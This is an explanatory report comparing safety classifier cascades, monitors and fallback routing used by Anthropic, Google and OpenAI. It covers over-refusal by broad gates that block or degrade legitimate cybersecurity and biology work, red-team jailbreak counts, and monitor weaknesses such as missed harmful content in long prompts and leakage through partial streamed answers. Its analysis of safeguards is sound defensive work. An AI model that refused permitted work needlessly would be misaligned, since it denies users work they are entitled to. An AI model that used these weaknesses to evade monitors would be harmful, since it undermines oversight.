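With *c1* close to zero and *c2* still 3, the cost formula gives 0.055 × 3, or 0.165 per exchange. The earlier cascade cost 1.3, about eight times as much, which matches the saving the team reported.

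Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems:

| System | Computing cost, relative to last generation | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation (separate input and output classifiers) | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production system (probe, then ensemble) | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

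The 3.5% is a share of the compute used by the previous generation's classifiers, not of the compute used to run Claude. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts the added compute at roughly 1% of the main model's for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

The same summary describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from 0.38%, but that comparison is generous because the 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper, which measured a different set of classifiers. The team's own version of the last-generation design refused 0.073% in production, and the drop from that figure is about a third. At 0.05%, the production system also flags slightly more than the two intermediate systems, which refused 0.038% and 0.036%, a difference of 120 to 140 flags per million exchanges.

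Design alone doesn't explain any of these differences. The four systems guarded three different Claude models, and the production system's rate comes from a month of running in shadow mode. A developer could also lower the 0.050% rate to 0.036% by raising the final threshold, but the system would then miss more harm. The production system does about as well as its predecessors on refusals, and its clear advantage is that it costs less to run.

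### How much the red-team counts show

Cunningham and colleagues tested robustness by paying red-teamers to try to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as well as an unguarded model's answer on a list of key details. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

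The counts are small, so the next table uses the exact method to calculate intervals. Each interval includes every true rate for which a count this high or higher and a count this low or lower would both have at least a 2.5% chance of occurring.

| System | Attempts | Vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
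| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

All four intervals overlap between 10.0 and 20.5 per million. If the last-generation and production systems were equally vulnerable, their 14 vulnerabilities would split 13 to 1 or 14 to 0 in the newer system's favour about 15% of the time. The order of the last three systems could easily be due to chance.

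Pooling the three newer systems gives a stronger result. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the old pair. A split that favourable would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time, which is modest evidence that reading both sides of a conversation helps. The pooled result does little to show whether the probe improved on the earlier cascade.

Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat attempts as independent. The production system received its 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, more than 100 an hour, so many must have been small variations on one idea or generated by a script.

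The campaigns also differed. Starting with the two-stage cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, and shifted reward money towards attacks that worked on every question. It gave participants sample questions with the marking criteria, which should have made them more effective. It also stopped deducting attempts from a credit allowance, which could have lowered the rate per attempt by encouraging low-effort attempts.

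The successful attacks also differed in severity. Four of the 13 against the last generation worked on all eight questions, with answers half as detailed as an unguarded model's. One attack did this against the exchange classifier, after what its finder reported as 100 hours of work, and none did against the production system. No attack in the bounty programme got fully detailed answers to all eight questions from the two-stage cascade. But experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that cascade with considerable effort and automated tools, so a clean result in a bounty programme depends on who took part.

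### A probe backed by Gemini

Google DeepMind's experiments give independent evidence for the same pairing. Kramár and colleagues put a probe in front of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they had prompted to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Their cascade has two thresholds on the probe's score:

```
score ≤ t1:         pass
t1 < score < t2:    Gemini decides
score ≥ t2:         block
```

Unlike Anthropic's probe, this one can block on its own when it is confident. One such cascade made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Escalating about 8% of requests to Flash also gave a lower error than either detector alone. Escalating more than the optimal share made the results worse, because Flash then overrode correct classifications by the probe. The error bars are wide, and most of the settings compared are not statistically distinguishable.

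Cascades with Flash as the second stage did better at every level of spending than cascades with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is bigger and costs more. On its own, Pro flagged fewer harmless security questions than Flash but missed more short attacks (16% compared with 8.6%).

The Google results also show how badly a first stage can fail on material unlike its training data. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short requests and tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, most of them ordinary code. A simple probe that averages over all tokens missed 99% of the harmful requests, because a few harmful sentences barely change the average over such a long prompt. A cascade with that probe as its first stage could have caught at most 1% of them.

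Taking the peak of a running average instead, much as Anthropic's streaming gate does, cut the misses to 1.7%. But this version also flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts, because a long prompt offers many chances for a peak. Escalating those would take a lot of compute, since they are the longest texts the second detector could receive. A more elaborate probe, which takes weighted averages within short windows and keeps the highest, missed 3% and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts. Cunningham and colleagues cut off their red-team exchanges at 20,000 tokens when they compared probes, so their comparisons don't show how Anthropic's probe handles very long conversations.

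### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-stage check for a programming model. A fast classifier first determines whether content is about cybersecurity, not whether it is harmful. If the content is about cybersecurity, a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard assigns it to a category in a written taxonomy of threats, and that category determines whether the user may see it.

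Recognising a subject is easier than recognising bad intent, and a security engineer and a criminal can ask much the same question, so it makes sense to leave judging intent to the slower model. But every legitimate question on the subject then goes to the second stage too, so the escalated share *e* can't fall much below the subject's share of traffic. This adds little computation for biology in a coding tool, but a lot for cybersecurity in a product for security teams.

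OpenAI set the topic filter's threshold so that it catches at least 90% of cybersecurity content. It then tested the reasoning monitor separately on deliberately hard examples, including attacks that an earlier version had missed and borderline cases:

| Reasoning monitor, hard examples | Harmful or high-risk items caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| User prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Model responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

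If the topic filter passed only 90% of such items on to the monitor, the chain would catch about 70% of the prompts and 80% of the responses. This is a rough estimate, since the two tests used different material and blatantly harmful requests may be easier than average to recognise as cybersecurity. Experts had judged three in four of the flagged responses acceptable. OpenAI says it accepted this to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible. The second stage therefore also produces many false positives, and this design has no third detector to correct them.

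For the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI changed the first stage. The two larger models, Sol and Terra, have an updated version of the older kind of topic classifier and new ones that read internal activations. A flag from any of them escalates the content, so the whole chain can catch more. Two classifiers that each catch 90% will together catch 99% if their misses are independent, but still only 90% if they miss the same items. Either way, *e* goes up, because every false positive from either classifier also goes to the reasoning monitor.

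Sol and Terra also have activation classifiers that detect signs that the model is about to write something harmful. When one fires, the system pauses the stream while a separate check decides whether to resume or block it. Most users never wait, and if 5% of answers pause for 0.4 seconds each, the average delay is 0.02 seconds.

OpenAI tested the GPT-5.6 chain end to end, again on difficult examples. The last column is calculated from the first two and shows what the overall figure would be if the prompt check and the answer check missed items independently.

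| Subject | Caught from the prompt | Caught from the answer | Caught overall | If misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

The overall figures are higher than the separate figures for prompts and answers, so they presumably count a conversation as caught if either check flags it. If so, checking prompts as well as answers adds five percentage points in biology and less than one in cybersecurity. The two cybersecurity checks miss almost the same conversations. Both use the same reasoning monitor and the same policy, so if the monitor misclassifies a case in one check, it will probably do so in the other.

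OpenAI tries to keep its layers independent by training the main model's refusals on biology separately from the classifiers. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the same practice for the company's newest model. Separate training should make a prompt that defeats either the model or the monitor less likely to defeat the other, but it does not address errors that the monitor repeats.

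Human testers have had more success against OpenAI's monitor than against Anthropic's production system. In 1,375 hours of testing the reasoning monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex, they found six universal jailbreaks that worked on all six test questions and 14 that worked on some. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its tests on GPT-5.6, often within hours. Its testers could read the monitor's reasoning and see its labels as they worked, which real attackers can't do.

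These results don't show which of the two designs is better. Anthropic's testers asked about weapons of mass destruction, where few ordinary users need detailed answers, so a gate can be strict. In cybersecurity, forbidden requests closely resemble everyday professional work, which makes the two harder for any detector to tell apart. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks that the institute reported before release, and the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

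## Sending flagged requests to a different model

Even a well-tuned chain of checks flags some legitimate requests. With fallback to a second model, the users who sent them get a weaker answer instead of none. Harmful requests also get an answer, so protection depends on the second model being less capable than the first in the flagged field.

### When a weaker answer beats a refusal

In the earlier example, 100 of a million requests are harmful, and a gate catches 95 of them. A mistaken refusal again counts as 1 unit of loss and releasing harm as 1,000, while a weaker answer counts as 0.1. Compared with refusing, fallback reduces the loss by 0.9 units for each legitimate request flagged, but it delivers a share *r* of the harm in the 95 harmful ones. How small *r* must be for fallback to do better than refusing depends on how many legitimate requests the gate flags.

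| Share of legitimate requests flagged | Number flagged | Fallback beats refusal if *r* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 5% | 50,000 | 47% |

If the gate is precise, refusing flagged requests is better than sending them to a second model, unless that model is almost harmless. A broad gate flags so many legitimate requests that using a second model would be better than refusing them all, even if that model did nearly half the harm. A more precise detector would be better still, but a developer may not have one yet.

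Anthropic was in that position when it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. Its cybersecurity gate is broad too. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual-use requests include penetration testing (an authorised attempt to break into a system) and writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw.
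- Low-risk dual-use requests lean towards defence, such as looking for flaws that other tools can already find.
- Benign requests cover everyday work like fixing known flaws and reading logs.

Anthropic intends to block the first two groups entirely. It expects to allow many low-risk requests, but it still blocks a large fraction of them as a "safety margin", so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

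The high-risk list includes finding software flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding these flaws, but if other models could find a flaw too, it would rather let Fable 5 find it and help fix it. An older model is a safe substitute for the high-risk requests because it would probably fail to find the flaws.

A weaker second model offers less protection against ransomware, which doesn't have to be sophisticated to do damage. For ransomware requests, the second model needs its own safeguards, and Anthropic's substitute models have them. These safeguards have to be more lenient than the check that flagged the request. If they applied the same standard, they would flag nearly every request sent to the second model, and those requests would be refused.

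### A flagged request in Anthropic's API

Suppose a developer's application asks Fable 5 to help plan a penetration test. In the API, nothing switches unless the developer has asked for it. The simplest way is to set a parameter called "fallbacks" to "default". As Anthropic documented the system in November 2026, the request then goes through these steps:

1. Fable 5's classifier flags the request and puts it in the category "cyber". Without fallback, the developer would now receive a refusal.
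2. The API finds the model Anthropic recommends for that category, Claude Opus 4.8, and runs the same request on it. This happens within the original call, so the user's wait for the first words includes the declined attempt.
3. The response names Opus 4.8 as the model that answered. A "fallback" block at the start of the content marks the handover and gives both models' names and the category of the flag. A separate usage record lists the two attempts.
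4. On later turns, the API sends the conversation straight to Opus 4.8, without trying Fable 5 first. Anthropic calls this sticky routing.

Developers can also name up to three substitutes, which the API tries in order, or handle the retry in their own software. If every model declines, the API returns the last model's refusal. Resending the request to Fable 5 rarely helps, because the text that triggered the flag is still in the conversation.

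When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, a streamed answer had no block marking the handover if the classifier had stopped the request before any text appeared, according to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026). The block now appears in that case. Turns that sticky routing sends directly to the second model still have no block, because no model declined them. An application that relies on the block to notify users would show the notice once and not again while Opus 4.8 kept answering. The usage record shows the switch on every turn.

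Sticky routing lasts about an hour. The API stores the name of the model that answered and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the conversation so far, but not the text itself. Anthropic doesn't guarantee the routing, so an application has to be ready for Fable 5 to try again at any time.

Keeping a conversation on the weaker model after a flag avoids an attempt on the original model that would almost certainly fail again, but it makes a false positive worse for the user. If a weaker answer is a tenth as bad as a refusal, ten weaker answers do as much harm as one refusal. A user flagged over one sentence at the start of a long conversation may get weaker answers to many later, unrelated questions.

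Bricken and colleagues explain that when several AI agents share a task, only the agent whose request the classifier flagged moves to the substitute model, while the others stay on Fable 5. The developer has to set up fallback separately for each agent's calls. If an agent without fallback has a request flagged, it gets a plain refusal.

The system also returns plain refusals when the second model is overloaded or the developer has reached that model's rate limit, so it fails closed for flagged requests. Suppose an application may send 30 requests a minute to Opus 4.8, and Fable 5's classifiers flag 50 in a minute. About 20 come back as refusals, each with the name of a model that the developer can try directly. Because of sticky routing, later turns in conversations that have already switched also count toward the limit. Ordinary error monitoring won't detect these refusals, since they count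 as successful responses. Anthropic advises developers to count refusals and fallback answers separately and set an alert for a growing gap between them.

### What a switch costs

Each model has its own cache of the text it has already processed, so a switch normally makes the second model process the whole conversation again. At the prices Bricken and colleagues give, writing text to the cache costs at least 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading it costs a tenth of the normal price. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, a switch would cost at least as much as 125,000 ordinary input tokens, compared with 10,000 if the second model had been answering all along. Anthropic gives developers a credit for the difference, which its own fallback tools apply automatically.

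At launch, Anthropic did not charge for requests that the classifier stopped before any output. It now charges for them in three categories: biology, the development of competing AI models, and attempts to extract a model's reasoning. It wants to disrupt people who probe its safeguards at scale, and says it chose categories where it measures few false positives. A biologist flagged by mistake now pays for the refused request as well as for the weaker answer. Cybersecurity refusals are still free unless the model had already begun to answer.

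Switching also complicates tests of what a model can do. *Fallbacks*, a guide to the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, warns that a refused task usually scores zero, the same as a task the model tried and failed. With fallback turned on, the score mixes two models' work. The software therefore records which model produced each answer, and testers can have refusals reported as errors.

### A flag in the middle of an answer

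A classifier can also fire when Fable 5 has already written part of its answer. What happens next depends on whether the application streams.

| | Streaming | Not streaming |
|---|---|---|
| Text Fable 5 has already written | Stays in the answer | Left out |
| What the second model works from | The request and the partial text | The request alone |
| Position of the fallback block | Where the second model takes over | At the start |
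| Charge for Fable 5's partial answer | Yes | Yes |

Keeping the partial text means the user doesn't see an answer vanish halfway through, but it weakens the safeguard. Opus 4.8 continues from text written by a more capable model, which may already include the step Opus 4.8 couldn't have worked out. The API limits this by passing on only the text of the answer, without Fable 5's reasoning or calls to other software. Without streaming, the second model writes the whole answer, so the protection depends only on what that model can and will do.

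Anthropic tells developers to discard a partial answer when fallback is off. An application that handles dangerous subjects could get the same protection with fallback on by not streaming, but every user would wait longer.

### Which model takes over

In Anthropic's own apps, automatic switching is on by default. After a switch, the app shows a notice, labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it, and keeps the conversation on that model until the user switches back. If automatic switching is off, a flag pauses the conversation so that the user can edit the message or choose another model.

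The substitute model depends on the flagged subject and the model the user started with. The table draws on Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The second also covers Opus 5.5, a more capable successor to Opus 5.

| Flagged subject | From Fable 5 | From Opus 5 | From Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
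| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | No fallback | Opus 5 |
| Development of frontier language models | An Opus model (Anthropic doesn't name it) | No fallback | Opus 5 |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Unclear | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

In each field, a flagged request goes to the most capable Opus model that has no fallback of its own in that field. Opus 5 can't take Fable 5's cybersecurity requests because requests it receives for exploits and penetration tests go to Opus 4.8. Opus 5 can take Fable 5's biology requests because Anthropic judged it less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could lead to significant risk. Its biology safeguards are similar to those of Opus 4.8.

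Opus 5.5 lost that role because it got better at biology. It now has its own classifiers, similar to Fable 5's, that send questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. Opus 5.5 still answers everyday health questions, such as how to read a lab result. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a page on the version released in November 2026, reports test results consistent with this decision. Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 are versions of the Fable models for approved users.

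| Test | Mythos 5.2 | Opus 5.5 without safeguards | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity (CyScenarioBench) | 76.3% | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Cybersecurity (CVE Rediscovery) | 89.6% | 81.3% | 78.3% |
| Protein design | 85.1% | 82.6% | 79.1% |

Without its safeguards, Opus 5.5 outscores Mythos 5.1 on all three tests, so it would be a poor choice to take over flagged requests from a Fable model in either field. Anthropic's table has no scores on these tests for Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, the two models that take over flagged requests from Fable 5.2, so it doesn't show how much ability a switch removes.

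The targets also change. When Fable 5 launched, Opus 4.8 received the flagged requests in both fields. By August 2026, Opus 5 was answering the biology questions. A better substitute gives legitimate users better answers, but it also gives more help to malicious users whose requests the gate diverts. Anthropic therefore has to reassess *r* whenever it changes the target, even if the classifier stays the same.

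Some flagged requests try to extract a model's reasoning, which competitors can use to train their own models, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic's apps block these requests outright on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. For Fable 5, Anthropic's user help lists distillation among the subjects that may cause a request to fall back to another model, while its developer guide says the category has no recommended substitute. Blocking makes more sense than switching models here, since the requester wants one particular model's reasoning and no other model can supply it. Developers sometimes trigger the flag innocently by asking for a "reasoning" field in the output, and they can ask for a short explanation instead.

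Text the user didn't type can trigger a switch. Anthropic says the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results, the app's memory and material from connected services. Someone who asks for a summary of the week's security news could be switched away from Fable 5 because one article describes an exploit. If the user switches back, the same text may trigger the flag again. Anthropic suggests editing the previous message, which presumably helps only if the edit removes the file or search result that caused the flag.

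### Codex: flagging a request or an account

OpenAI introduced a similar system in Codex, its coding tool, with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors checked for signs of suspicious cyber activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic.

Some of these checks applied to whole accounts, whereas Anthropic's switch applies to one conversation. OpenAI told affected users that they could get GPT-5.3-Codex back by verifying their identity, and said it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases.

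Whether the gate flags individual requests or whole accounts matters most to people for whom security is a small part of their work. Suppose a programmer sends 200 requests in a day, five of them about security. A gate that flags individual requests sends at most those five to GPT-5.2, assuming it doesn't wrongly flag any others, while a gate that flags the account sends all 200.

Account-level checks can catch someone who splits a harmful task into innocent-looking steps, because each request may pass on its own while the pattern across 50 requests is suspicious. They also make it less useful to reword a flagged request until it passes. But flagging an account should require stronger evidence than flagging one request, because a mistake affects much more legitimate work.

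Users soon reported that requests were being flagged by mistake. In *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the technology forum Hacker News, a subscriber described Codex becoming slower and behaving differently during the day. The subscriber turned on logging and found that GPT-5.2 had answered a request in a GPT-5.3-Codex session on 12 February. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's own forum, another user accused the company of locking people out with false cybersecurity alarms.

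The log is good evidence that a switch took place, but it doesn't show why. Some users blamed a bug that had flagged accounts by mistake and said OpenAI had since fixed it. OpenAI acknowledges in its guide that its systems may occasionally flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, and gives users a command for reporting mistakes. The guide doesn't mention the bug or say how many accounts the monitors flagged wrongly, so it doesn't confirm the users' explanation.

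Poor notification made the problem worse. When OpenAI wrote the guide, only an early test version of the Codex command-line tool displayed a notice when the model was switched, though API logs also showed which model had answered. OpenAI promised notices in its other Codex products within days. Until then, a user whose answers suddenly got worse could easily have blamed the model or their own instructions.

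OpenAI's API handles its specialised cybersecurity models, GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, differently. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI can temporarily suspend access when suspicious activity exceeds a threshold, and requests then return an error. If the developer's application sends a separate identifier for each end user, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, the whole organisation can lose access. OpenAI may also block individual requests from organisations whose data it doesn't retain.

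Suspension prevents a second model from giving harmful help, because none answers. But it can stop all of a customer's work with the model, and customers who want access back before the usual seven days end have to contact support.

### ChatGPT: switching to a more careful model

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a router that sent some ChatGPT conversations to a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It would switch to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed to handle such conversations with extra care.

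Here the second model doesn't have to be weaker. A person in crisis should get a better answer from it, so a correct flag helps the user. A mistaken flag is still a drawback, particularly for someone who chose the original model for its tone. Many users had become attached to GPT-4o, an older model with a warm tone, and had complained that GPT-5 was cold.

Users objected that the router was switching too often and without telling them. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that in one user's tests, the router often sent harmless emotional or personal messages to a stricter model, along with questions about the model's persona or awareness. These were informal tests of a system that OpenAI was still adjusting, so they don't give a reliable false-positive rate. Critics also called the router patronising and said it blurred the distinction between protecting children and restricting adults.

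OpenAI first presented this kind of routing as a response to "acute distress", a much narrower category than sensitive and emotional topics. The wider category probably catches more people in distress who don't say so directly, but it also includes much ordinary conversation.

Turley replied that ChatGPT decided message by message whether to switch models, that each switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. He compared the system to OpenAI's existing practice of sending hard questions to its reasoning models. His reply answers part of the complaint, because one emotional message wouldn't move the rest of the conversation to another model, as it could under sticky routing. But users who don't suspect a switch have no reason to ask about one, and a visible notice like Anthropic's would have addressed that problem. Turley also didn't say how often the router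 was wrong.

On 3 October 2025, days after Turley's statement, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the updated model with the August version, scoring each by the share of its answers that didn't break OpenAI's content policies.

| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health (signs of delusions, psychosis or mania) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
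| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm, stated intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly and used language models to grade the answers, so the low August scores don't mean the older model usually failed people in distress. OpenAI also gives no scores for GPT-4o or for the model that users found behind the router, so the results don't show whether routing improved anyone's answers.

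The update shows that a developer can sometimes reduce the need for a switch. If the second model is safer because it responds more carefully, the developer can train the default model to do the same. In cybersecurity and biology, however, the danger comes from the model's abilities. Making Fable 5 as weak as its substitutes in those fields would remove the risk, but approved researchers would lose the same abilities, since Fable and Mythos share one underlying model.

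### How much help the second model still gives

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a value for *r*, the share of harm that remains after a switch. Anthropic says Opus 5 cannot give a malicious user as much help with biology as Fable 5 can, and OpenAI calls GPT-5.2 "less cyber-capable". Neither statement is precise enough to show whether the second model gives a tenth or two-thirds of the dangerous help that the first would give.

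*r* depends on how often the second model answers the harmful requests that the gate diverts, and on how useful those answers are compared with the first model's. If the second model answered 30% of these requests, and each answer did half as much harm as the first model's would, *r* would be 15%. With the figures used above, fallback would then be better than refusal only if the gate flagged more than about 1.6% of legitimate requests.

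Anthropic could measure this by sending harmful test questions through the full fallback path and scoring the final answers for detail, as it does in its jailbreak tests. The test should include conversations where the classifier fires midway, since the second model can then build on what the first has already written. It should also include requests that the second model declines, because scoring that model without its safeguards would overstate the harm.

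Data on how much rerouting hinders legitimate users is almost as hard to find. Anthropic reports on its Fable 5.2 page that the model scored 74.6% with its safeguards on in a test of scientific research by AI agents, while Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The small gap suggests that the safeguards rarely interfere with general scientific work. But Anthropic doesn't report how many tasks the classifiers flagged or what happened to them, and an average over many sciences could hide a large drop in biology.

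The companies' figures on frequency don't show what share of requests in a particular field are diverted, either. Anthropic reported that its August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, but not how many remained. A cut of that size would reduce a diversion rate of 20% to 3%, or a rate of 80% to 12%. OpenAI's "very small portion" of traffic could still include most of the requests from a security team.

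## Changing the model's own behaviour on flagged inputs

Fallback needs a second model that is safer than the first. A developer without one can keep the same model and change how it computes the answer to a flagged request. The developer can change the prompt, the weights, how each token is chosen, or the model's internal activations. In each case the model still writes an answer, which may be harmful. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from experiments on small open models.

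### Advice instead of a refusal

Huang and colleagues call their method of turning a flag into advice Guardian-as-an-Advisor. Written beside the hard gate, it is:

```
label is "harmless":   y = f(x)                          (both designs)
any other label:       y = r                             (hard gate)
                       y = f([label; explanation] + x)   (advice)
```

The plus sign joins two pieces of text. Their guard, GuardAdvisor, also writes advice for harmless requests that contain typing errors or other noise, or that the model can't answer honestly without admitting a limit. For example, if a user asks for the live weather in Paris, GuardAdvisor writes that the model can't look it up.

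Huang and colleagues tested the advice on these two kinds of harmless request. GPT-4o-mini answered each request with and without advice, and a language model judged which answer was better. The researchers also tried two general models as advisers. Ties account for the remaining percentage in each case.

| Adviser | Noisy requests: advice helped | Noisy requests: advice hurt | Honesty requests: advice helped | Honesty requests: advice hurt |
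|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardAdvisor | 63% | 34% | 69% | 28% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46% | 52% | 64% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 39% | 59% | 54% | 44% |

Even GuardAdvisor's advice made about three answers in ten worse, and on noisy requests GPT-4o's did more harm than good.

Neither test includes a harmful request, so the results don't show how often a model gives a harmful answer despite the advice. Huang and colleagues call this probability *β* and prove a bound instead of measuring it:

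```
risk with advice ≤ risk with hard gate + β × (share of requests flagged)
```

A developer can make *β* zero by forcing the model to begin with a refusal, but that brings back the hard gate. They argue that *β* will be tiny without forcing, partly because extra information can never hurt an ideal decision-maker. However, the results with GPT-4o's advice show that a language model is not an ideal decision-maker.

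In the earlier example, a gate flags 95 harmful requests and about 1,000 legitimate ones, and releasing a harmful answer is 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken refusal. Replacing refusals with advice saves at most 1,000 units of loss and adds 95,000*β*, so it is an improvement only if *β* is below about 1%. A test on about 300 flagged harmful requests could show this. If the model gave no harmful answers, *β* would be under 1% for requests of that kind, with 95% confidence.

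GuardAdvisor's training also suits a hard gate better than an adviser. After the first stage of training, it classified 98% of harmful requests and 69% of harmless ones correctly. After the second stage, the figures were 86% and 95%. Reducing false positives is less useful for an adviser, because a false positive only adds a paragraph of advice. The harmful requests that the guard now misses reach the model without advice.

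The extra delay was 2% to 3% when 1 request in 1,000 was harmful, and 8% to 10% when 1 in 10 was. These figures leave out second attempts for noisy and honesty requests, which may be more common than harmful ones. Advice works through any text interface, while the other methods in this section require access to the model's weights or activations.

### An adapter that a gate turns up and down

An adapter is a small set of added weights, Δ*W*, that changes what a layer computes while the original weights *W* stay as they were. Developers usually switch an adapter on for every request. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a gate that gives each prompt a score *g* between 0 and 1 and scales the adapter by it. If *h* is the list of numbers entering the layer, the layer computes:

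```
W·h + g·ΔW·h
```

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and suppose that a large first output makes the model more likely to comply and a large second output makes it more likely to refuse. (Real layers are not this tidy.)

```
W = [2 1]     ΔW = [-1 -1]     h = (1, 1)
    [0 1]          [ 1  1]

W·h = (3, 1)       ΔW·h = (-2, 2)

g = 0:     (3, 1)               the original model
g = 0.5:   (3, 1) + (-1, 1) = (2, 2)
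g = 1:     (3, 1) + (-2, 2) = (1, 3)
```

At *g* = 0 the model is identical to the original, and at *g* = 1 the adapter has its full effect. At *g* = 0.5 the model may comply, refuse, or write something in between.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the adapter small by representing Δ*W* as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the adapter stores about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

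The gate is a small neural network that computes *g* from the prompt's hidden states at three layers. The pipeline runs the prompt once with the adapter off to get *g*, then uses that value for the whole answer. The model therefore processes every prompt twice, and *g* can't rise if the answer turns harmful halfway through.

Training used about 262,000 prompts, including harmful ones in disguise and harmless ones that look like jailbreaks. The adapter learned only from harmful prompts paired with safe answers. The gate learned from all the prompts, with an extra penalty whenever a harmful prompt's score was not far enough above a harmless one's:

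```
penalty = max(0, m − (g_harmful − g_harmless))
```

Here *m* is the target gap in training. When the gate was trained without this penalty, Google's Gemma 2 2B refused 14.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 9.6% under the full method.

The table compares CLEAR with two always-on alternatives trained on the same data. Full fine-tuning changes all the model's weights, and a standard adapter stays at full strength for every request. HarmBench contains harmful requests, GSM8K contains school maths problems, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions.

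| Model and method | Harmful answers on HarmBench | Harmful XSTest prompts refused | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | GSM8K correct | MMLU correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 32.3% | 88.5% | 2.8% | 75.1% | 66.8% |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.0% | 94.0% | 10.8% | 66.3% | 63.9% |
| Always-on adapter | 0.0% | 82.5% | 6.4% | 66.7% | 64.2% |
| CLEAR | 0.5% | 92.5% | 4.8% | 73.5% | 63.6% |
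| Gemma 2 2B, original | 9.5% | 48.5% | 4.8% | 46.5% | 56.7% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.0% | 90.0% | 5.2% | 38.1% | 55.5% |
| Always-on adapter | 1.0% | 88.5% | 4.4% | 38.2% | 54.5% |
| CLEAR | 0.0% | 96.0% | 9.6% | 41.6% | 55.4% |

On Llama 3, CLEAR stops nearly as many harmful answers as the always-on adapter and keeps most of the maths ability that the adapter loses, but it has the lowest MMLU score of the four. CLEAR doesn't change the original weights, so any loss on harmless questions must come from *g* being above zero when it shouldn't be. On Gemma, CLEAR loses five points in maths and refuses 24 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, twice as many as the original model and more than either always-on method.

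Training that changes a model for every input doesn't have to make it much less capable. The same paper tested Llama-3-8B-RR, an always-on variant from earlier research, which scored 76.4% in maths and refused only 2.4% of the harmless XSTest prompts, but gave harmful answers to 15.5% of HarmBench prompts.

*CLEAR* measures routing errors on XSTest by counting a prompt as sent to the adapter if *g* is at least 0.5. It reports that its gate, which is about 12,000 times smaller than Llama Guard 3, strikes a favourable balance between sending harmless prompts to the adapter and missing harmful ones. If Meta's Prompt Guard had been the gate, it would have sent nearly every prompt to the adapter, including harmless ones, because it was built to detect prompt injection.

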